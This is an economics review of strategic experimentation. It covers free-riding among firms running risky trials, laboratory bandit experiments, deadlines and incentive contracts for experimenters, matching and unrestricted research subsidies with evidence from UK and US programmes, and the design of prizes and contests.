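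Hörner and colleagues' theorem also excludes sudden bad news, such as an accident that reveals a flaw. They conjecture, but have not proved, that firms could reach efficiency in this case too. Near the planner's stopping point, a lone firm would already have quit whether or not a breakdown had just occurred, so the others could always carry out the full punishment. Even if the conjecture is right, an agreement that is best for the firms would produce too many trials when breakdowns also injure outsiders.

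### What people did in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested whether people reach the best equilibrium. They put 100 participants at a university in Sydney in groups of two or three. Each participant could switch at any moment between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky one. The risky option had a 1/2 probability of being good. If it was good, it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, and if it was bad, it paid nothing. Each group played six games, each of which ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

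Group members saw each other's choices and payoffs. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for all members or bad for all. In the control groups, its quality was independent for each member, so nobody could learn about their own risky option by watching the others.

In this design, the best equilibrium and the Markov equilibria imply clearly different behavior. Because successes are conclusive, the members of a group in the best equilibrium run trials until the belief falls to 0.233, the belief at which a lone player would stop, and then all stop. Participants in both kinds of group should therefore follow the same simple rule, and the only difference should be that groups with a common quality learn faster. In the Markov equilibria available to these participants, they would instead take turns running trials.

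| | Two players, common quality | Two players, control | Three players, common quality | Three players, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on trials in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players following a simple stopping rule | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Share of time with exactly one player running trials | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player in each game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

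The free-riding range is the set of beliefs at which at least one player free-rides in any Markov equilibrium. It runs from 0.233 to 0.343 for pairs and from 0.233 to 0.361 for groups of three. The third row covers only the time before a group's first success.

The participants understood that the others' results were useful. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the others' payoffs much more when the quality was common, and they also earned more. But they did not play the best equilibrium. Hoelzemann and Klein find their behaviour closer to the turn-taking of the Markov equilibria, more clearly in pairs than in groups of three. The fit is only rough, because participants already cut back on trials at beliefs high enough that running them is the best choice whatever the others do. At those beliefs, pairs with a common quality spent 68% of their time on trials, compared with 90% in the control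 groups.

This is a warning against assuming that firms will settle on the best equilibrium just because it is simple and pays most. It is weaker evidence about negotiated agreements, because dividers separated the participants to limit communication, so no one could propose a scheme or announce a threat. Participants also had little to gain from an agreement. For pairs, the best equilibrium has an expected payoff of 1,699 points, less than 1% above the 1,688 to 1,691 points of the Markov equilibria. Because successes were conclusive, the threat could only have made trials faster. Testing the theorem's more striking claim, that the threat can also hold firms to trials no lone firm would run, requires an experiment with inconclusive news, which Hoelzemann and Klein suggest for future work.

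Other experiments found more cooperation, though apparently not because of threats. In *Strategic Experimentation with Uniform Bandit*, Kwon reports that people generated more information in groups than alone, contrary to his model's prediction. They responded only to the current belief and ignored what others had done, so fear of punishment can't explain the extra trials.

In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) studied pairs who could work on a project in two stages. Participants ran more trials when their partner could see their effort, although theory predicts fewer in this setting. Brütt finds no convincing evidence that partners were rewarding or punishing each other, and attributes the increase to people leading by example and setting a norm of high effort. Her participants shared the payoff from any success, which competing firms usually don't,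 but a public register of who is running trials could still be worth having even if nobody believes that the others would stop.

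## Deadlines and contracts when effort cannot be observed

The threat of stopping works only if firms can see who has shirked. Often they can't, and neither can a funder who pays outsiders to run trials. Deadlines and success bonuses can still get people to work, but the trials then usually end too early.

### Why partners put work off

Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, studied partners in a joint project that may be impossible. Each partner bears the cost of her own effort, which the others can't see. The first breakthrough ends the project and pays every partner the same amount. Bonatti and Hörner found that free-riding makes the partners work less and put off work. Their effort declines over time but never quite stops, and the delay before a success grows with the number of partners.

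An example with four partners shows why. They believe with probability *p* = 1/2 that their project is feasible. A breakthrough pays each of them *v* = 3. Full-time work costs a partner *c* = 1 per unit of time and, if the project is feasible, produces a breakthrough on average once per unit of time. The discount rate *r* is 1. A partner working alone would work full-time until her belief fell to 1/3, where the expected reward of 3*p* equals the cost.

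Now suppose she considers putting off a little work for a moment. If another partner succeeds in the meantime, she never has to do it. With *U* for the combined effort of the others, this saving is worth *pUc*. Against it stands the cost of receiving the net gain from her work later, which is *r*(*pv* − *c*). In the symmetric equilibrium the two are equal, so

*U* = *r*(*v*/*c* − 1/*p*).

As failures accumulate, *p* and *U* fall, and *U* reaches zero at a belief of 1/3. Because the formula does not contain *N*, the combined effort of all partners but one is *U* in a team of any size. Total effort is therefore *U* × *N*/(*N* − 1), which gets smaller as the team grows. At a belief of 1/2, two partners together do 2 units of work per unit of time, four do 1.33, and ten do 1.11. At a belief of 0.4, four partners together do two thirds of the work that one would do alone.

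Letting partners watch one another can make matters worse because, as the first section explained, a partner who visibly slacks gets the others to work harder later, while one who slacks unseen does not. Hörner and Skrzypacz add that hidden slacking tends to correct itself, because the slacker knows that fewer attempts have failed than her partners think, so she is more optimistic than they are and more willing to return to work.

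How much partners procrastinate also depends on the kind of project. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann 2025) models a team that needs an unknown total amount of effort to succeed. Early effort encourages everyone to work more later if past work makes the next hour more likely to bring success, as when a team is getting through a long list of necessary steps. But early effort discourages everyone if past work without success makes the next hour less promising, which is usually the case in trials of an unproven option.

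Real teams may work harder and delay less than this. In *From Me to We*, Chakraborty and Fenig (2022) found that workers in teams were more productive from the first day and less inclined to delay, which they attribute partly to stronger intrinsic motivation. Brütt's participants, described in the previous section, also worked more when their partner could see them. A funder should therefore look for signs of procrastination before paying for measures to reduce it.

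### What a deadline gains and loses

A deadline makes it harder to leave work until later. The best one for the partners is the longest that still has everyone working full-time from the start. If it were any longer, they would begin by coasting, and if it were any shorter, they would lose trials that are worth running. At the best deadline *T*, a partner is only just willing to work at the outset:

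*pv* − *c* = *p*(*Nv* − *c*)(1 − e^(−(*N* + *r*)*T*))/(*N* + *r*).

The left-hand side is the immediate net return on her work. The right-hand side is the probability that the project is feasible, multiplied by her expected payoff from the rest of the project if it is. She gives up that payoff by succeeding now. A later deadline raises the payoff and so weakens her reason to start. For the four partners, *T* is 0.12.

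| | No deadline | Best deadline | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief when work ends | 0.33 (in the limit) | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Total trial time if nothing succeeds | 0.69 (in the limit) | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| Calendar time needed | unending | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Chance of success if the project is feasible | 50% (in the limit) | 38% | 91% |
| Expected payoff per partner | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.82 |

With a deadline, the partners finish in 0.12 units of time the work that would otherwise take them 0.55. But they also stop sooner, and their payoff rises by only about half a percent. If the project is feasible, their gain from earlier successes exactly offsets their loss from missed ones, so they benefit overall only by wasting less effort when the project is impossible. A deadline on its own therefore speeds up the work but slightly worsens the shortage of trials, and a funder who cares mainly about whether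 the discovery happens may not want one.

The deadline must also hold after failure, when everyone will want to move it. At a belief of 0.38, another unit of work gives each partner an expected 1.14 and takes 1 from whoever does it, so even the partner doing the work would vote for an extension. If the partners expect an extension, the original date no longer gives them a reason to hurry. The date is more believable if somebody outside the team controls it, or if the money or the laboratory booking really runs out.

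According to *Procrastination in teams and contract design* (Weinschenk, 2016), a deadline does not benefit a team that can adjust its effort often and write the best possible contract for its members. That contract may have to treat identical partners differently.

### Partners who hide a success

In the models so far, everyone learns of a breakthrough at once. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) studies two partners who can hide their own successes, as when two entrepreneurs raise money separately for a shared venture. The project is known to be feasible. Either partner can end the work and implement the project at any time, and until then waiting itself reduces both partners' payoffs.

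Suppose the first success is worth 3 to each partner and the second only another 0.5. Full-time work again costs 1 per unit of time and produces one success per unit on average, while waiting costs each partner 0.05. A partner who has succeeded won't work for the extra 0.5, but would be glad if the other partner produced it. Announcing her success would stop the other partner's work, so she stays silent when the deadline is close.

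A partner who is still working increasingly suspects over time that the other has already succeeded. She keeps working as long as the probability φ that the other has not succeeded satisfies 3φ + 0.5(1 − φ) ≥ 1, or φ ≥ 0.2. If both work full-time until they succeed, φ falls to 0.2 after 1.61 units of time, and Campbell and colleagues prove that this is the best deadline.

Any deadline between 1.61 and 8 produces the same expected number of successes, because the partners spread the same work over a longer period. With a deadline beyond 8, they start by working 5% of the time and announce any success immediately, but they stop announcing successes when 8 units of time remain. A funder who hears nothing and grants an extension may therefore be extending a project that someone has already finished.

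Making successes public would end the silence, but the partners would then work full-time only during the last 0.83 units. Campbell and colleagues show that partners always do better with private successes if they set the deadline well. But in this example, public successes are better if the deadline is shorter than 0.83 units, because the partners would work full-time anyway and the silence would only waste time.

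When the project is known to be feasible and successes are public, a deadline can only hurt the partners. A deadline can help if the partners are unsure whether the project is feasible, as in Bonatti and Hörner's model, or if they can hide their successes.

### Paying one experimenter

A funder who hires an experimenter can choose what to pay for success as well as set a deadline. *Contracts for Experimentation*, by Halac, Kartik and Liu, gives the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. Nobody knows whether the target is attainable in time. The firm knows more than Netflix about its own ability, and Netflix can't see how hard the firm works.

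This example leaves ability aside for now. A project is feasible with probability 1/2, and if it is, each trial succeeds with probability 1/2. Each trial costs the experimenter 1 in effort, there is time for two trials, and nobody discounts the future. The experimenter has no money of her own, so the funder can reward success but can't charge her a fee or fine her for failure.

The first trial succeeds with probability 1/4, so if the funder wants only one trial, a bonus of 4 for success just covers the effort. If that trial fails, the believed probability that the project is feasible drops to 1/3. A second trial would then succeed with probability 1/6, so it needs a bonus of 6.

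The break-even offer for an experimenter who runs both trials is therefore 4 for a success in the first period and 6 for one in the second. With this offer, she does better by skipping the first trial. The funder sees no success and concludes that a trial has failed, while she knows that none has taken place and still thinks the project is good with probability 1/2. Her expected bonus in the second period is then 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, which leaves her 0.5 after the cost of her effort. The funder gets only one trial and, if it succeeds, pays 6 for it instead of 4.

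To get both trials, the funder has to make the first trial also worth 0.5 to the experimenter, which takes a bonus of 6 in both periods. Moroni (2022), in *Experimentation in organizations*, calls such an excess over the cost of effort a procrastination rent, because the experimenter earns it by being able to delay.

The second trial raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/8. Its expected effort is 0.75, since it takes place only if the first fails. If success is worth *V*, a planner would run the second trial whenever *V*/8 exceeds 0.75, or *V* exceeds 6. The funder also has to pay the rent of 0.5, so it allows the trial only if *V* exceeds 10. When *V* is between 6 and 10, the funder gives up a worthwhile second trial because allowing it would mean paying more for the first.

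The gap widens quickly with more periods. A third trial is worth running if success is worth more than 10, but it requires a bonus of 10 in all three periods, so the funder will pay for it only if success is worth more than 34. If success is worth 30, a planner would order up to four trials, while the funder would pay for two.

If the experimenter can pay in advance, the funder can charge her 0.5 for the contract, recover the whole rent, and go back to allowing the second trial above 6. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, prove more generally that hidden effort causes no loss of trials if the experimenter can pay up front and the funder knows her ability. Alternatively, the funder can advance her 5.5 and require her to repay 6 if she has no success by the end. Publishers use a similar arrangement when they require authors to return the advance for a book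 they fail to deliver.

Verifying trials also works, because the funder can then pay 1 for each. When *V* is above 10, an audit that costs less than 0.5 per project pays for itself. Partners who only watch one another don't get this benefit, because no contract pays them for observed work.

Here too, the funder must commit to the end date. Suppose *V* is 8 and the funder announces a single trial with a bonus of 4. After a failure, the funder would profit from offering 6 for another trial. An experimenter who foresees this skips the first trial and collects her 0.5 in the second period. The funder therefore needs a reputation for refusing profitable extensions, or a rule that prevents it from granting them.

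### Diverted money and unknown ability

Trials often use the funder's money as well as the experimenter's effort. Moroni describes models by Bergemann and Hege and by Hörner and Samuelson in which the experimenter can keep money meant for trials, and points out that preventing this is harder than motivating someone who merely can't pay a fine. If the funder in the two-trial example covers each trial's cost of 1, and the experimenter can pocket that money, the funder has to offer a bonus of 7 for success on the first trial and 6 for success on the second. The first bonus is higher because an early success ends the funding. The funder now pays for a first trial only if *V* exceeds 8 and for a second only if it exceeds 18, while a planner's thresholds are still 4 and 6.

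Even when experimenters can pay in advance, some trials are lost if the funder doesn't know how able they are. Suppose that on a feasible project, less able experimenters succeed with probability 1/2 per trial and more able ones with probability 3/4. The funder would like to offer the less able two trials, with a bonus of 6 and a fee of 0.5. But a more able experimenter could take that contract, run one trial, and expect to gain 0.75, so any contract the funder offers her has to give her at least that much. If the funder limits the less able to one trial, with a bonus of 4 and no fee, it has to give the more able experimenter only 0.5.

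At *V* = 8, dropping the second trial costs the funder 0.25 for each less able experimenter and saves 0.25 for each more able one, so the funder gains from dropping it if more than half of the experimenters are more able. Halac and colleagues prove more generally that the more able experimenters run the efficient number of trials, while the funder typically stops the less able ones too soon.

A better pool of applicants can therefore produce fewer discoveries. In the example, the average chance of success falls from 42% to 36% as the share of more able experimenters passes one half, so a funder can't judge its contracts by the success rate alone.

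### Hiring several experimenters

In a partnership where everyone shares the reward, adding people slows the work. Moroni shows that the opposite holds if the funder can see who succeeded and pays only that person. An experimenter who waits then risks losing the bonus to somebody else, so the funder can pay her less to work without delay. With *n* identical experimenters and a single task, the funder's best contract has all of them work at full speed and stops them after *n*/(*n* + 1) of the efficient time.

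The four firms in the example could hire outside contractors on these terms. A success would be worth 6 to the firms in total, the lump sum of 2 plus a gain of 1 for each firm. If a unit of trial time costs a contractor 1, the efficient amount is still the planner's 1.61 units.

| Contractors | Trial time the firms pay for | Stopping belief | Chance of finding a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 55% |
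| 2 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 66% |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.22 | 72% |
| 9 | 1.45 | 0.19 | 77% |
| Efficient benchmark | 1.61 | 0.17 | 80% |

Each additional contractor adds less than the one before, so if recruiting costs anything, the firms should stop at some finite number. A contest with a fixed prize also makes experimenters compete, but it raises separate questions about what to tell them during the contest.

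Free-riding returns when a project has two uncertain stages and everyone moves on to the second once somebody completes the first. An experimenter can then let the others do the early work and still earn rents later. Moroni finds that the funder may respond by giving identical people unequal assignments from the beginning, because the others can free-ride less on someone with a small role. The funder also rewards whoever completes the first stage with a larger role in the second, rather than a cash bonus of the same cost, because the larger role also gets more work done. A funder that insists on equal shares will therefore either pay more or get fewer trials.

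### Setting the bonus, the end date and the number of experimenters

The bonus should usually rise slowly. In the two-trial example, if a payment one period later is worth only 0.9 as much, the right bonuses are 5.8 and then 6. Halac and colleagues' formula sets the bonus in each period *t* at

*b*ₜ = (1 − δ)*c*/*q*ₜ + δ*b*ₜ₊₁,

where δ is the value today of 1 received next period and *q*ₜ is the chance that the trial succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. In the last period, the bonus is *c*/*q*ₜ. A bonus that rises faster than the discount rate invites experimenters to sit on a success until the price goes up. If reported successes cluster just after each increase, the schedule is probably too steep. If early successes are much rarer than the funder's estimate of feasibility implies, the early bonuses may be too low, although the estimate could also be wrong.

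People who are paid only at the end may not follow through. Halac and colleagues cite a field experiment in Zambia that charged farmers for taking up a new tree species and rewarded them if the trees survived for a year. Of the farmers who had paid, 35% had no trees a year later. Halac and colleagues suggest that spreading rewards over time might improve follow-through, though nobody had tested this when they wrote.

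A deadline is too late if projects with long deadlines succeed no more often than comparable projects with short ones. A burst of work just before the deadline is weaker evidence that it is too late. Külpmann shows that when each increase in pace takes more effort than the last, work speeds up at the end even if the team follows the schedule that is best for it as a whole. Frequent extensions suggest that nobody believes the deadline. A deadline may be too early if experimenters would gladly run another trial for a bonus well below the value of a success. The funder shouldn't simply grant that trial, because experimenters who expected it would delay the earlier ones. It should look for a way to verify effort or charge an entry fee, and then set a later deadline from the start. A public agency has more reason to do this, because any rent it pays also carries the shadow cost of public funds.

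To decide how many experimenters to hire, a funder should first find out whether it can tell who produced a success. If it can't, it has to reward the whole team, and the team is too large if total effort falls when people join. If it can, adding experimenters should bring the first success sooner and let the funder keep the trials going longer. The funder has hired enough when these gains no longer cover the cost of recruiting and equipping another experimenter.

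## Subsidizing the cost of trials

If a funder can check that trials take place, it can pay for them whether or not they succeed. The right payment depends on what a trial is worth to everyone except the firm that runs it.

### Paying for what the other firms learn

A Pigouvian subsidy, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a payment equal to the benefit that an activity gives other people. In the four-firm example, the planner runs the last trial at a belief of 1/6. That trial brings each of the other three firms an expected gain of 1/6 per unit of time. The subsidy is therefore 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 per unit of trial time, or half the income from the safe option.

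A firm that runs this trial gives up a safe income of 1. It expects 1/3 from the risky option, 1/6 from being able to switch after a success, and 1/2 from the funder. These add up to the safe income, so the firm stops where the planner would. Because only the last trial determines the stopping belief, the funder can pay the same 1/2 for all trial time and doesn't need to know what the firms believe.

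But each firm would still rather let another go first. At a belief of 0.2, a firm that runs one last short trial gets 1.1 per unit of time, including the subsidy, and gives up 1, so it gains 0.1. If another firm runs the trial instead, the first firm gains 0.2 and gives up nothing. Running the trial is better than watching only at beliefs above 1/4.

In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, the four subsidized firms run trials full-time until the belief falls to about 0.24, then slow down sharply, and at 0.2 each spends less than 4% of its time on trials. Without the subsidy, they would start to slow down at 0.48, so the subsidy removes much of the delay, though not its cause. By the time the planner would have finished all 1.61 units of trial time, the subsidized firms have run 1.27, compared with 0.36 without a subsidy. The subsidy does much less for an option that looks poor from the outset,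 because the firms start at beliefs where they spend little time on trials even with the subsidy.

### Matching, earmarked and unrestricted funding

In *Subsidizing research programs with "if" and "when" uncertainty*, Besanko, Tong and Wu (2018) asked how a government should subsidize research when firms know much more than it does about the chance of success. The government in their model doesn't know which of the firms' possible beliefs are more likely. It can see what firms spend on trials, and everyone can see a breakthrough. The analysis doesn't cover payments for success, which are the subject of the next section.

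Suppose trials cost a firm *c* per unit of time and, if the project is feasible, produce a breakthrough at rate λ. The breakthrough is worth *W* to the firm that makes it, *L* to each of the other *N* − 1 firms, and *C* to consumers, over and above what they pay. The planner stops at a belief of

*c* / (λ[*C* + *W* + (*N* − 1)*L*]).

The four-firm example fits this model with *c* = 1 (the safe income given up), *W* = 3 (the lump sum of 2 plus the gain of 1 from switching), *L* = 1 (the other firms' gain) and *C* = 0. With these values, the formula again gives 1/6.

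Besanko and colleagues compare three kinds of funding. A matching subsidy repays a fixed share *m* of what a firm spends on trials. Earmarked funding pays for a minimum amount of trial work, which the firm must carry out. Unrestricted funding gives the firm *G* per unit of time, to spend on anything, until somebody makes a breakthrough.

Matching makes each trial cheaper for the firm, which lowers its stopping belief. The Pigouvian subsidy of 1/2 in the example is a match of one half. If consumers also gained 6 from a breakthrough, the match would have to rise to three quarters, because the firms would ignore a larger share of the benefit.

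Earmarked funding can reduce the work that gets done. Suppose the government pays a lone firm to spend half its time on trials. By the formula in the paper, the firm adds work at its own expense only above a belief of 1/2, whereas without funding it would have worked full-time down to 1/3. At a belief of 0.4, the funding therefore cuts the firm's effort from full-time to half-time, an effect economists call crowding out. The firm does less because the funded work already gives it a free chance at the prize, and a quick success would end the funding. When several firms compete, earmarked funding can reduce free-riding, because a rival's success would also end the free chance. But the funded work continues however low the belief falls.

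An unrestricted grant can remove the gain from waiting. In the example, suppose each firm receives 1 per unit of time until somebody succeeds. This income is worth 1 today if no success ever comes. When one firm succeeds, each of the others gains 1 from the discovery but loses a grant worth 1, so it gains nothing by letting others go first.

Unfortunately, a firm's own success ends its grant too, which cuts the prize from 3 to 2. With the grant alone, the firms would stop at a belief of 1/2. In the example that is where they start, so they would run no trials at all. The grant needs a match alongside it to make up for the smaller prize. With a discount rate of *r*, the firms' stopping belief is

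*c*(1 − *m*) / (λ[*W* − *G*/*r*]).

Besanko and colleagues prove that the following combination achieves the efficient benchmark:

*G* = *rL* and *m* = (*C* + *NL*) / (*C* + *W* + (*N* − 1)*L*).

In the example, this means a grant of 1 and a match of two thirds. Each firm pays a third of the cost of a trial for a net prize of 2, so it works full-time until the belief reaches 1/6 and then stops.

### What happens when public money is costly

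The combination works whatever the firms believe at the start, but it is very expensive. If the risky option is bad, no breakthrough ever comes, and the government forever pays every firm what it would have earned from the safe option. Whether this matters depends on the shadow cost of public funds, which is the extra cost to the economy of raising a unit of tax. If it is zero, the grant only moves money from taxpayers to firms. Besanko and colleagues don't assign the shadow cost a value, so the 0.25 in the table is only an illustration. All amounts are expected present values for the four firms together, and the gains are measured against taking the safe option throughout.

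| | No subsidy | Match of 1/2 | Grant of 1 and match of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping belief | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Belief at which firms slow down | 0.48 | 0.24 | never |
| Public spending | 0 | 0.46 | 3.29 |
| Gain net of public spending, no shadow cost | 0.61 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Same gain, shadow cost of 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The grant yields an improvement of only 0.01, because the trials that firms put off under a match alone, at beliefs between 1/6 and 0.24, are barely worth running. A shadow cost of just 1% makes the match alone the better policy. At 25%, combining the grant and the match does worse than no subsidy.

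Besanko and colleagues prove that once public money has a shadow cost, no single subsidy is best for every belief the firms might hold. If firms are certain that the project is feasible, they will pursue it without a subsidy, so the best subsidy is zero. If they put the probability at 0.3, they will run no trials unless they are subsidized. A government that doesn't know what the firms believe therefore can't choose a policy that is right in both cases.

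The paper therefore applies a cautious rule called max-min, under which the government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under a pure match, firms that think the project hopeless run no trials and claim nothing, so the worst outcome is zero. A grant or an earmarked programme pays out even then. Only pure matching subsidies pass the test, and only up to a maximum rate. Writing *B* for the benefit of a breakthrough to everyone except the firm that makes it, and γ for the shadow cost, the maximum is

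*m* = [*B*/(1 + γ)] / [*W* + *B*/(1 + γ)].

In the example, *B* is 3, so the maximum subsidy rate is 50% with no shadow cost, 44% when γ is 0.25, and 40% when γ is 0.5. The corresponding stopping beliefs are 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20. A higher rate would pay for trials that cost the public more than they are worth.

The max-min rule is a weak argument for subsidizing anything, though, because every rate from zero to the maximum satisfies it. Besanko and colleagues choose the maximum because they also want to avoid too little research. A funder with even a rough idea of the firms' beliefs would do better to weigh the likely cases. The example still supports matching under this approach, since its table assumes a belief of 1/2 and matching gives the better result.

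Even at the maximum rate, a matching subsidy still leaves firms waiting for one another to run trials. Besanko and colleagues find that a lower rate would do more if the firms could decide on their trials jointly, in a consortium.

### What real subsidies have achieved

The effect of a subsidy is hard to measure because the firms that get one usually differ from those that don't. The most convincing studies compare firms that just qualified with firms that just missed out.

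Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, studied a change in British tax relief for research, which works much like matching funds. Companies could deduct more than they spent on research from their taxable profits, and small companies could deduct more than large ones. In August 2008 the government raised the asset limit for qualifying as a small company from €43 million to €86 million. It also set the extra deduction at 75% of research spending for small companies and 30% for large ones. The study covered 5,744 firms that had assets between €61 million and €111 million in 2007, before the new limit took effect.

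From 2009 to 2011, firms just below the new limit spent about £63,000 a year more on research than firms just above it and filed about 0.05 more patents a year. Before the change, the yearly averages were £74,000 and 0.066 patents. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that between 2006 and 2011 the whole scheme produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of tax money.

The study also tested whether one firm's research helps other firms, which is the benefit a Pigouvian subsidy is meant to pay for. In fields with no more than about 200 firms, extra research by one firm raised patenting at others working on similar technology. The increase at each of these firms was 22% to 40% of the increase at the firm doing the research, depending on the calculation. The study found no clear effect in larger fields. These estimates support subsidizing research for its spillovers but are too uncertain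 to set a rate.

American energy grants provide a test of funding without matching funds. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) examined applications from more than 4,500 small firms between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so firms just above and below the cutoff were similar. The first-phase grant, up to $150,000 for about nine months of work, raised a firm's later citation-weighted patents by about 250% and its employment by about 19%.

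Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. It doubled citation-weighted patents but had no significant effect on employment or revenue. On these figures, its effect on patents per dollar was roughly a tenth of the first grant's. Even this may overstate the effect, because there were too few applicants to compare near-winners with near-losers, and the losers may have been weaker firms. According to Howell's summary in the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40% of first-phase winners never applied for the second grant.

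In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell found that a first-phase grant, which required no match, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. Theory suggests that such grants are the most likely to crowd out private money. Crowding out did appear in a northern Italian programme that, according to Howell, required firms to share the cost. In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014), Bronzini and Iachini compared that programme's applicants on either side of the qualifying score and found no significant rise in investment overall, although small firms did invest more.

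The most likely explanation is that many real firms can't raise the money for a trial they consider worthwhile, whereas Besanko and colleagues assume they always can. Howell finds stronger effects among firms short of finance, as do Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. Such a firm may be unable to pay its share under a matching grant, so a small grant up front can do more. A large firm with cash can take the same grant and cut its own spending. But the programmes also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. None of these studies tested whether firms had been waiting for one another, so they don't show how much of the extra research came from reducing free-riding.

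### Designing the subsidy

The funder first has to define which trials qualify and which costs count. The subsidy is meant to pay for what others learn, so a trial should qualify only if its result is shared. In the four-firm example, the whole cost of a trial is lost income, so matching recorded spending would pay nothing. The funder should instead pay a fixed amount for each verified period of trial work. Matching recorded spending works better where most of the cost is equipment and wages, as with an oil well.

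A funder has to verify what a trial cost as well as that it took place. If a firm reports spending 100 on a trial that cost 60, a match of one half gives it 50, or 83% of the true cost. In the example, firms that did this would keep experimenting until their belief fell to about 0.06, far below the planner's cutoff of 1/6. Firms can also relabel ordinary work as research. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study of Chinese tax incentives in which about 30% of the additional research was relabelled. The rise in British patents is evidence against large-scale relabelling there, because firms didn't need patents to claim the relief. A funder can make the same check by comparing claimed trials with results that it doesn't pay for.

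Support should end once a success has shown that the risky option works, because further work on it is then ordinary business. In the example, a firm that hid its first success could collect the subsidy of 1/2 on top of an average income of 2. The funder therefore needs access to results, and should recover payments made after an undisclosed success.

If no success comes, a match ends by itself when firms no longer think trials are worth their share of the cost. This is useful when firms know more than the funder, which might choose an end date that cuts off good trials. Besanko and colleagues suggest that an end date could still speed up work, but they doubt that it would produce the efficient result alone, and firms could continue at their own expense afterwards. An early end date would defeat the purpose of an unrestricted grant, because as the date approaches, firms have less grant left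 to lose and it becomes worthwhile again to wait for another firm's success.

The hardest problem is to avoid paying for trials that firms would eventually have run anyway. About half of the expected spending on the four firms' match goes to such trials when the starting belief is 1/2, and about 90% when it is 0.9. The money stays with the firms and gets some of the trials done sooner, so it isn't all lost, but the public bears the shadow cost on every unit spent.

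To avoid paying for trials that firms would run anyway, a government can subsidize only increases over past spending. The American research tax credit does this, whereas the British relief covers all qualifying research. But if the baseline follows recent spending, a firm that spends more this year qualifies for less next year. The government could instead wait until firms have stopped experimenting on their own, but a firm that expects this can stop early to qualify.

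Choosing recipients carefully seems more promising. Howell found larger effects among young firms, and each earlier award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by about 20%. A funder can therefore limit repeat awards and give priority to new applicants that lack other finance. Among established firms, it can fund only trials whose prospects have become too poor for any firm to continue alone but still justify the cost to the group. If those trials could harm outsiders, the funder must subtract the expected harm from the payment.

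## Prizes and contests for success

A funder that can't observe trials can still offer a prize if it can recognize a success. Nobody gains by merely claiming to have run a trial, and the funder doesn't need to audit costs or decide in advance who is likely to succeed. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, call this "pull" funding and see it as a supplement to the "push" funding of grants and subsidies. But contestants have to finance their own trials and bear the loss if these fail, which excludes many of the cash-poor firms that responded best to grants.

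### What a prize costs in the four-firm example

A firm needs an extra 1/2 per unit of trial time to run the planner's last trial, at a belief of 1/6. The subsidy in the previous section paid this amount directly. At that belief, a prize for the first success adds 1/6 of its value per unit of trial time, so the prize has to be 3, which is also the combined gain of the other three firms from a success.

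The prize reduces free-riding more than the subsidy does, because a firm that waits may lose the prize to another. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, the four firms work full-time until their belief falls to about 0.20, compared with 0.24 under the subsidy. They therefore complete 1.39 of the planner's 1.61 units at full speed, instead of 1.14.

But the prize costs about twice as much as the subsidy. The subsidy pays 1/2 per unit of trial time at every belief. The prize pays an expected 3*p* per unit, which is 1.5 at the starting belief of 1/2, where the firms would run some trials without any help. If trials continue until one succeeds or the belief falls to 1/6, the chance of a success is 40%, so the prize's expected outlay before discounting is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The subsidy's is 1/2 × 1.2 = 0.6, because the expected trial time is 1.2 units. With discounting and a shadow cost of public funds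 of 0.25, the total gain net of public spending is 0.81 with the prize, 0.95 with the subsidy and 0.61 with neither.

A funder who can verify trials cheaply should therefore usually subsidize them. A prize that starts low and rises would waste less money on the early, promising trials, but it would also give firms a reason to wait. The risk that a rival will succeed first limits how long they can do so.

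### Who shares the prize, and what contestants are told

In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) asked how to design a contest when nobody knows whether the innovation is feasible. In their model, *N* contestants initially believe it is feasible with probability *p*₀. Each chooses how hard to work, which the others can't see. Work costs *c* per unit and, if the innovation is feasible, produces a success at rate λ. Only the funder and the successful contestant see the success. The funder has a prize *w* and needs only one success. Nobody discounts the future, and the contestants care only about the prize, so unlike the four firms, they gain nothing from a rival's discovery.

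The funder can give the whole prize to the first contestant who succeeds, or share it, for example equally among all who succeed by the deadline. It can also choose whether to announce each success immediately or say nothing until the deadline.

Suppose first that the winner takes all and the funder announces successes. A contestant works as long as the expected prize, *p*λ*w*, covers the cost *c*. Everyone therefore works full-time until the belief *p* falls to *c*/(λ*w*). Adding contestants makes the belief reach that level sooner but doesn't change the chance of success.

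Sharing the prize can't improve on this if the funder still announces successes. While nobody has succeeded, the next success can earn at most *w*, so no one will work when their belief is below *c*/(λ*w*). Sharing can motivate contestants only after somebody else has succeeded, when the funder no longer needs their work.

Hiding successes doesn't help either if the winner still takes the whole prize. A contestant can win only if all the others have failed, so not knowing their results gives her no extra hope, and she also has to worry that someone has already won.

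If the funder both hides successes and shares the prize, a contestant is encouraged by the thought that a rival may already have succeeded, because that would prove the innovation is feasible and she could still earn a share. The funder only needs contestants to keep working while none of them has succeeded, and during that time they are more hopeful if they don't know about one another's failures.

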